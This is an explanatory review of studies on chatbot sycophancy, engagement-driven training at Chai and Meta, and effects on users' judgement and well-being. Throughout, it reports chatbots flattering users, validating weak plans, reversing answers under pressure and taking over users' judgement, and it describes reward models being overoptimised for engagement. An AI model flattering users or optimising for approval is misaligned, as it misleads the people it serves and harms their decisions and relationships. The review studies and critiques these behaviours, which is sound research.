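After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on five-point scales. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer sincerely. Participants did not know which version they had talked to.

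Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often, compared with an average rate of 65% across both versions. These differences are small, and the one in repeat choice falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of about three points to roughly zero. The result is good evidence that this amount of extra flattery did not attract people, though only weak evidence that extra flattery repels them.

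Participants responded more strongly to the underlying model than to how flattering it was. Conlon and Schwardmann also randomised whether each chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. People rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and they chose it again 5.6 percentage points more often. In this experiment, a company would have gained more by upgrading its model than it would have lost by making it more flattering.

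The main aim of the experiment was to find out whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In each task, the researchers measured the gap between the average decisions of people who initially leaned towards a higher choice and people who leaned towards a lower one. They then calculated how a chat changed that gap:

change in gap = effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low.

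The baseline chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103. This narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Flattery thus weakened the benefit of advice but did not make people's choices more extreme than they were without advice.

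Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that the gap would narrow by as much as it did. The survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

The researchers favor the explanation that people learned from the chatbot. After talking to the baseline version, participants made decisions that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Their choices also converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts.

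Users may also discount flattery. If a user expects a chatbot to overstate its support for a plan and subtracts the amount she expects, the remaining error is the actual overstatement minus the expected one. A flattering chatbot then does no harm on average to someone who knows how much it flatters, but it misleads someone who expects less. Consistent with this, the baseline chatbot made choices converge more among people who used AI at least weekly. This is only a correlation, since frequent users may differ in other ways.

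### How both results could be true

People may like some flattery but dislike too much of it, so they could prefer a validating chatbot to a harsh one but an ordinary chatbot to an effusive one. Cheng and colleagues instructed their validating chatbot to side with users, but it endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Their experiment therefore shows that people preferred roughly the current level of validation to condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann started near the current level and found no gain from increasing it. They suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want.

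Their data fit that suggestion but do not show which level users prefer. Users preferred a chatbot whose considerations were 62% supportive to one at 77%. If they like one level best, and their liking falls off equally on either side of it, that level must be below the midpoint of about 70%. It could be 62% or 45%, for example. To find out whether users would accept less flattery than they get now, researchers would need to also test a less sycophantic version that is still courteous and competent.

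The two changes also differ in size. Moving from condemnation to validation reverses the chatbot's verdict on the user, while moving from 62% to 77% supportive considerations makes an already favorable answer more favorable. Even if people had strong feelings about flattery, the second change would probably have affected their ratings less.

The two teams also asked people about very different things. Someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus wants the right figure and isn't helped by praise, while someone describing a fight with a sister may want comfort as well as advice, and their opinion of themselves is at stake. Participants in the economic experiment asked for AI help more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones.

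Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks in how much the chatbot narrowed the gap. But their moral tasks included sharing a few dollars with a stranger and supporting a hypothetical policy, which are not much like admitting fault to a relative. They acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved. They also point out that the experiments on personal conflict had no group that decided without AI. Those experiments show how the effects of validation and criticism differ, but they cannot show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

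Participants in the economic experiment could also compare several chatbots, while each person in the live chats about personal conflict talked to only one. A person may find one supportive answer thoughtful, but after six or seven supportive answers to unrelated questions, they may start to notice that the chatbot supports everything.

### The flattery that people notice

People complain publicly about flattery, which suggests that they don't simply like it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They searched for words related to sycophancy.

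Many users found the praise at the start of answers irritating rather than harmful. They wanted ChatGPT to answer the question without first calling it beautiful or perfect. Some also disliked the offers of further help at the end, which they saw as an attempt to keep them engaged.

Other users complained about the substance of the answers. One person building a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported every one. A user with health anxiety complained that it fed their anxiety by supplying illness statistics without asking why they wanted them. Others noticed that it reversed its answers when they reworded a question. Users checked for sycophancy by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, comparing releases of ChatGPT, or pretending to be someone else.

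Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose, and they argue against removing it altogether. They estimate that about 9.5% of the forum discussion they studied expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 1.4% concerned addiction. The team counted words in material it had found by searching for the topic, on a forum whose members choose to discuss chatbots, so these figures cannot be used to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users dislike flattery.

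The complaints still indicate which forms of sycophancy people can detect. Formulaic praise is easy to spot, and the startup founder could expose unconditional agreement by testing for it. Without a test, agreement is much harder to recognise. Participants in the political experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people called the validating chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the critical one.

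This fits Rehani and colleagues' finding that fawning put onlookers off, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. A company that responded to complaints by cutting the compliments might therefore please its users while leaving the uncritical agreement in place. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment cannot show whether people minded the praise or the agreement, because the more sycophantic chatbot gave more of both.

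### Telling people about the flattery

If people like sycophantic chatbots partly because they mistake agreement for objectivity, a warning might change their minds. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who had experienced an interpersonal conflict. Everyone discussed their conflict with the same validating version of GPT-4o, and the researchers varied only a banner above the chat.

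One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read the same warning with an added sentence about negative effects on relationships and well-being.

Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people see the chatbot as less objective and trust it less. They also made people less willing to return to it, by 0.15 standard deviations for the shorter warning and 0.11 for the longer one. But neither warning reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

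The published confidence intervals from the earlier live chats suggest that validation, compared with criticism, raised willingness to return by about 0.3 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by about 0.6. By this rough comparison, the warnings offset perhaps a third to a half of the effect on willingness to return. The warnings' estimated effect on people's belief that they were right was less than 0.1 standard deviations and could not be distinguished from zero.

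The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the warnings. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if they could exclude an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals for the two warnings include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The title's claim that warnings do not shift the chatbot's influence is therefore slightly stronger than the data support.

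Even so, participants who learned that the chatbot validates everyone trusted it less, but this barely affected their conclusions. That is some evidence against the idea that users discount the flattery they expect. Similarly, participants in the *Science* experiments rated a reply lower when they believed that an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may work through feelings. The warnings did not make people feel any less understood, validated or cared for. Participants may also have accepted that the chatbot flatters people in general but doubted that it was flattering them. Or most participants may have already known that chatbots flatter and discounted the praise as much as they ever would.

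These results mean that a company that warns users about sycophancy could lose some engagement without protecting users' judgement. They also show that people prefer a validating chatbot partly because they don't know, or aren't thinking about, how it behaves. People who had read the warning were less keen to return, and their preference was a little closer to a considered one.

### From a single session to retention

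None of these experiments measured retention. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions, but did not check whether anyone did. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a choice with real consequences, though it affected only one later conversation in a session that typically lasted an hour. Both teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so participants had a reason to use the chatbot whether or not they liked it. Ordinary users return only if they remember the chatbot, have something to ask and choose it over a search engine, a friend or a rival product.

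A single session also ends before most advice has had any consequences. Someone who decides not to apologise to her sister may feel good about the chatbot that afternoon, but less so when her sister stops calling. If she never connects the estrangement to the chatbot's advice, she may go back to the chatbot for comfort. Repeated compliments may also become tiresome or turn into a habit. Only research that follows people for weeks or longer can detect such changes.

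Short sessions may also underrepresent the heavy users who matter most to a company's engagement figures. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day sends far more messages than someone who uses it once a week, but an experiment that gives everyone the same eight turns counts them equally. If a small group of heavy users especially values affirmation, the flattering version could increase total time spent even though the average participant likes it slightly less.

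Companies can also respond to much smaller differences than these researchers could detect. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated a change of 1.5 percentage points from about 9,000 choices, and the result was borderline. An A/B test with a million users in each group could reliably detect a change of about 0.2 points in a return rate near 65%.

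## Studies of how chatbot use affects people over time

A company that trains on ratings and return visits assumes that what people choose today will still serve them later. Researchers can test this assumption by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, recording how much people like the chatbots, and checking how those people are doing weeks later. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Over those days, repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than its knowledge of the user did.

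### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In the longest of five studies, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

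The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. GPT-4o tends to validate users even when not told to, so a second step removed any validating language from its answers. Many earlier experiments lacked this comparison between a flattering chatbot and one that neither flatters nor criticises.

Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood by it, and increasingly so as the weeks passed. The table shows their other differences from the neutral group, in standard deviations.

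| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI rather than close friends and family for advice | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 (not significant) |

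Social satisfaction was only slightly lower in the sycophantic group, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The finding is also tentative because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance. Of those four, only the inclination to ask AI for advice changed. Because the comparison is with the neutral chatbot, the difference could mean either that the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it.

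The claim in the title that human interaction feels "more effortful" is based on a separate study of 592 people, who each had one conversation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26). The study measured only expectations, since nobody then had the conversation with the friend, partner or relative. It also gives no evidence that the effect builds up with use, because each person talked to the chatbot only once.

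When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Together, the studies suggest that people prefer validation to neutrality in personal matters but get no lasting benefit from it. Some evidence also points to a small social harm.

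### Liking a chatbot and benefiting from it

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may keep smoking without much pleasure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting, along with mental and social health, in a trial of 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

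The researchers altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, talks about experiences it claims to have had and acts as if it cares about the user. Warmth differs from sycophancy, but a company that follows its users' reactions could end up with a chatbot that shows either.

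After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and grown to like the others more. They did not find the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful. A company that tested the chatbots for only a day would have ranked them correctly but overestimated the lasting difference in appeal almost threefold.

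The results for wanting were different. People with relationship-seeking chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. By the end, their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about six points higher. Yet their emotional health was no different from that of people with relationship-avoiding chatbots (95% confidence interval: −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). Their social health was 0.04 standard deviations better, which is also compatible with no effect. These results make a large average benefit or harm unlikely.

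Individual responses varied around these averages. Kirk and colleagues found that 45% of participants came to both like and want their chatbot more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. Random variation in ratings would put some people in the second group anyway, so the comparison between chatbots is more informative than the 23% figure. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more but like it less.

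These results weaken Kleinberg and colleagues' case for trusting retention more than session length, because participants' desire to come back grew without any measurable gain in health. However, Kirk and colleagues recorded feelings and intentions but did not observe whether anyone sought out a companion chatbot afterwards.

The fact that people follow a chatbot's advice does not show that it helps them either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up after two weeks, and 60% had followed the advice even on severe personal problems. Participants' well-being had not improved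 significantly more than after casual conversation. The advice was not necessarily bad, since one conversation may be too little to change general well-being.

Chatbots can also benefit their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an AI app designed to improve students' well-being. Students with the app did better on measures of positive mood than a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among those with the app. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the results don't reflect only its most enthusiastic users. Developers can measure well-being directly, as this trial did, instead of inferring it from how much people use a product.

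### Why heavy users fare worse

In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT that attracted attention because the heaviest users fared worst on average. One, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), was OpenAI's analysis of its own platform. It included 4,076 survey responses from people who used voice mode. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample.

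The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Most power users rarely or never had emotional conversations with it, but for a small number these made up more than half of their conversations. The survey was voluntary and mainly covered how people saw ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about how they were doing in general.

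*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the other study, a trial in which 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and reported more compulsive use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' scores early in the study.

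That does not show that heavy use caused the problems, because participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot. Suppose someone's partner moves out in the second week. By the end of the month, she is lonelier and has talked to ChatGPT far more than before. The data would link her loneliness to her chatbot use even if the conversations had comforted her. Adjusting for her earlier loneliness would not help, because her partner moved out later. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, which summarizes both studies, describes such links as "not causal".

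The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month may have been due to the season or holidays. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not finish, and those who finished may have differed from those who dropped out.

The randomised part of the trial gives weak evidence against a simple link between time spent using ChatGPT and harm. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those limited to text, but did not end up worse off. However, the difference was less than two minutes a day, and talking aloud may have benefits of its own.

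Longer studies have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But losing touch with friends could also lead someone both to rely on a chatbot and to feel worse. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about who drops out.

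To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would need to randomise how much people use chatbots, for example by limiting some willing heavy users to half an hour a day. Whether or not heavy use causes harm, a company that judges its chatbot by minutes of use has a problem, because it gives the most weight to heavy users, who are doing worse on average.

### How people rate advice after acting on it

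Ratings given at the end of a chat don't measure what happens afterward. Sharma and colleagues provide partial evidence on this. They used an automated method to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for risks to users' beliefs, moral judgements and actions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, most often because Claude validated what users already thought. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Because programming makes up about 40% of use, a company's overall average would understate the risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

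Among over 500,000 rated conversations, the researchers found a higher thumbs-up rate for risky ones, but this did not hold for every kind of actual harm. Ratings were well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted or made moral judgements against their own values, but still above it when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some users had cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships because of their new beliefs, usually without expressing regret.

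Later ratings may correct only for harms that people notice. The evidence for this is limited. The researchers identified harm by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well, so the low ratings partly reflect the method. The researchers also compared different conversations rather than asking the same people before and after they acted, and they could not tell how users would have rated a more careful answer.

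A company's reward model may not favour the same answers as its users. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random, so the reward model neither worsened nor reduced the problem.

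### Optimising for well-being instead of approval

If approval is an unreliable guide to benefit, a company could try to train for benefit directly. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one mode trained this way. Users would have to switch it on, and could then choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them.

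Days or weeks after a conversation, the company would ask willing users whether they regretted what they did, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards their goals. Studies could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The company would first use the answers to evaluate models and, if the answers proved reliable, to train them.

Training is harder, because developers cannot tell from a regret reported in March which sentence in January caused it. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal. The easiest to produce would score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. A harder option is a model that predicts the outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by their eventual results. They give the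 example of a user who keeps asking whether someone is interested in her. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but hearing it for weeks may stop her from facing the truth, and rating each answer separately would not detect this.

Although such outcomes are noisy, a company could use them for evaluation if it surveyed enough users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week study, it would need about 400 survey responses for each version of its chatbot. If only 37% of people replied, as in the Character.AI study, it would have to ask about 1,100 users per version. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 6,300 responses per version, which is still feasible for a large provider. Privacy is a more serious difficulty, since the surveys would cover people's most personal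 conversations. Anderson and colleagues would keep data collection voluntary and minimal.

A chatbot trained to minimise regret would be rewarded for convincing people of falsehoods they never discover. In the Claude data, for example, some users acted on false beliefs and stood by them. A well-being score can be overoptimised, like an approval score, so a company would still need to check accuracy separately.

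Another objection is that a company would be deciding what is good for adults. Suppose people who leave secure jobs tend to report lower life satisfaction six months later. A chatbot trained on that measure might learn to discourage the candle-maker from resigning, even if her plan is sound. She may care more about independence than satisfaction and be willing to accept a bad year. A company also has commercial reasons to define well-being to include frequent use of its product.

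Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, could override the chatbot's advice and could switch the mode off. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. They concede that some paternalism would remain, since default settings and labels also steer people.

How far the objection applies depends on what the company measures. A company that later asks the candle-maker whether the advice served her goals is relying on her own considered preference, while one that scores her life satisfaction replaces that preference with a standard someone else picked. Training on approval isn't neutral either, because it puts her opinion at the end of a chat ahead of her opinion six months later.

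An optional mode may also miss the people who would benefit most, since those who come for validation have little reason to turn it on. Giving them more information may not be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, conclude from the experiment on warning labels that companies need to change how the model itself behaves. A less sycophantic default would reach everyone, including adults who never asked for it and may prefer the flattery.

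## Published results of training chatbots for engagement

A company with millions of users can train a chatbot on their behaviour, give it to a random share of them and count how many come back, which few academic researchers can do. Chai Research and Meta have published results of this kind. Both found that such training can substantially raise engagement in products people use for companionship and entertainment, but neither reported how sycophantic its chatbots became.

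### Chai's character app

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging without paying anyone to rank answers. The researchers started with GPT-J, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on novels because fine-tuning it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

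The training data labeled a reply as good if the user went on to send a certain number of further messages, or if the user did not press the button to regenerate it. A reward model learned to predict these labels from millions of past replies. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This was not reinforcement learning, because the chatbot itself never changed.

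Adding a reward model to the chatbot lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In groups of at least 10,000 new users, it also raised retention 30 days after the first conversation by up to 30.3%. This is a relative gain, so if 10 in 100 users of the ordinary chatbot had still been active on day 30, about 13 in 100 would have been active with the reward model.

The two headline figures seem to come from different tests. In the 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models. The one with the best retention lengthened conversations by much less than 70%.

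| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that produced the longest conversations produced the smallest gain in retention. The difference is probably real, given a margin of error of about 4.5 points on each retention figure. This result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a product can lengthen sessions without becoming much more valuable to its users. People regenerate a reply when they notice it is bad, so avoiding such replies may improve the conversation in a way they remember the next day. Irvine and colleagues did not test this explanation.

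The gains in retention also grew over the 30 days, so they probably did not come only from novelty. Users' ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A reward model trained to predict at least three stars, so that the chatbot would avoid replies users disliked, lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

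It is hard to tell what the winning replies had in common. They may have been more flattering, but GPT-J was a weak model even then, and a reward model could have helped simply by discarding replies that made no sense. A year later, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that three small models taking turns at random kept Chai's users more engaged than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. People evidently came back to the app for more than the models' general ability.

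### How Meta trained its AI characters

Meta's account is newer and much more detailed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025. The team's stated goal was to improve engagement.

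Training for each version began with conversations from the previous one. The team filtered these for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix. At least 10% of the examples had to be conversation openings, because first impressions matter, and no character could supply more than 3%. In one A/B test, engagement per active user was 10.6% higher for a model trained on requests from the latest version's users than for one trained on older requests.

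Paid annotators then compared pairs of replies and ranked them by how engaging they were. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. In a separate task, they gently challenged the characters to see whether they stayed in the roles their creators had written.

The team used the rankings to train its main reward model. It also trained smaller models on user signals, including one that predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes and another that predicted a thumbs up. The team used these two to help choose examples for fine-tuning. For each request, a model wrote several replies, and the team kept the best one if its score was high enough.

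The team next used supervised fine-tuning to train the chatbot on these examples, then ran a small round of training on preferred and rejected replies to fix urgent safety and style problems. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning against the reward model built from the annotators' rankings. They did not use the user-signal models as rewards at this stage because the chatbot could too easily exploit their flaws.

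Finally, each candidate went through offline tests and a seven-day A/B test, in which about 10% of traffic typically went to the new version and 10% to the current one. Users therefore supplied the conversations, and their behaviour helped to pick the examples and determined whether a version counted as an improvement. Annotators supplied the reward, but they were instructed to judge how engaging a reply was, so every stage favoured engagement.

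### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which people used the product:

breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test).

Suppose the average user of the current version is active on 25% of days, or 1.75 days a week. If the new version raises this to 27.2%, or about 1.9 days, the lift is

100 × (0.272 / 0.250 − 1) = 8.8%.

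Depth is the amount of engagement per person, counting only people who used the product at all:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement.

The largest lifts Meta reported were 8.8% and 19.4%, the latter in depth of engagement. If engagement means messages sent, a 19.4% rise in depth would take active users from 50 messages a week to 59.7. These message counts are hypothetical because Meta published only the percentage changes.

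Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who stay away. If 50 light users send 10 messages each and 50 heavy users send 90 each, the average is 50. If ten of the light users stop coming, the average rises to about 54, although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

The table shows the results for the eight deployed versions, each compared with the version then in use. The last two columns give the new version's offline win rate, as judged by the reward model. "User" refers to conversations with the public, and "internal" to those with staff, contractors and other testers.

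| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

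In Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, though they write that seven did. Version 8 raised depth but slightly lowered breadth. Some of the changes are too small to distinguish from zero, but versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had statistically significant gains on both measures.

The eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74% if every change had lasted, but a seven-day test is too short to show whether they did. Kirk and colleagues found that the extra appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot shrank by almost two-thirds within a month.

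Some versions also changed more than the way the characters talked. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. Version 10 let the chatbot send pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's gain.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 is a clear case of overoptimisation. On conversations with the public, the reward model ranked its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed. On internal conversations, the reward model had ranked the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning sign.

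Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot too far, towards replies for which the reward model's scores were unreliable.

The team responded by deciding that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between its win rates on user and internal conversations should count as a sign of trouble. Version 14 reached 68.1%, although Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, before the ceiling existed, and did well. The gap between the two win rates looks like the better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, but one failure is not enough to establish a rule.

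The ceiling also protects Meta from a reward model that has stopped predicting engagement, which is a narrower problem than sycophancy. A version that brought people back by flattering them would still pass, even if its replies were bad for them.

### What Meta tracked and what it left out

Nie and colleagues monitored characteristics of the chatbot's replies including length, lists, emojis, positive sentiment, broken instructions, preachiness, stock phrases and needless refusals. They report no measure of sycophancy, users' well-being or the quality of personal advice. They also used safety classifiers, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful output) and standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

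Several of the tracked characteristics improved. Positive sentiment rose from 47.3% of replies in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, and preachy replies became less common. People dislike lectures from a chatbot, so this may well have made the characters better company. But these measures cannot distinguish a kinder chatbot from a more sycophantic one, because a character that praised the candle-maker's plan would score well on both, while one that warned her about it might do worse.

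Nie and colleagues kept user signals out of reinforcement learning partly because users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on those ratings learns to favour the pleasantries, which the team compares to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They also found that users rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the concrete answer that follows it, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.

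Meta's engineers therefore knew that ratings could teach a chatbot to flatter, and they limited how much they relied on those ratings. But they treated the flattery as a flaw in the reward and did not report checking whether the finished chatbot flattered people. The published results don't show whether sycophancy rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Another team at Meta did use a user signal as a direct reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. The signal was the "love" reaction, a heart that users can add by pressing and holding a reply. They do this for only about one message in a thousand.

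The team chose hearts because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs up was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already like a product are likely both to give hearts and to return.

A reward model trained on a million examples learned to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model, together with checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety, to block releases that users would like less.

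The team then trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight of the love reward. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The team tested each version on at least a million requests.

| Weight on love | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

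A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The version that gained the most hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, and both versions trained on love scored lower on safety. Han and colleagues' summary, that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", is therefore generous.

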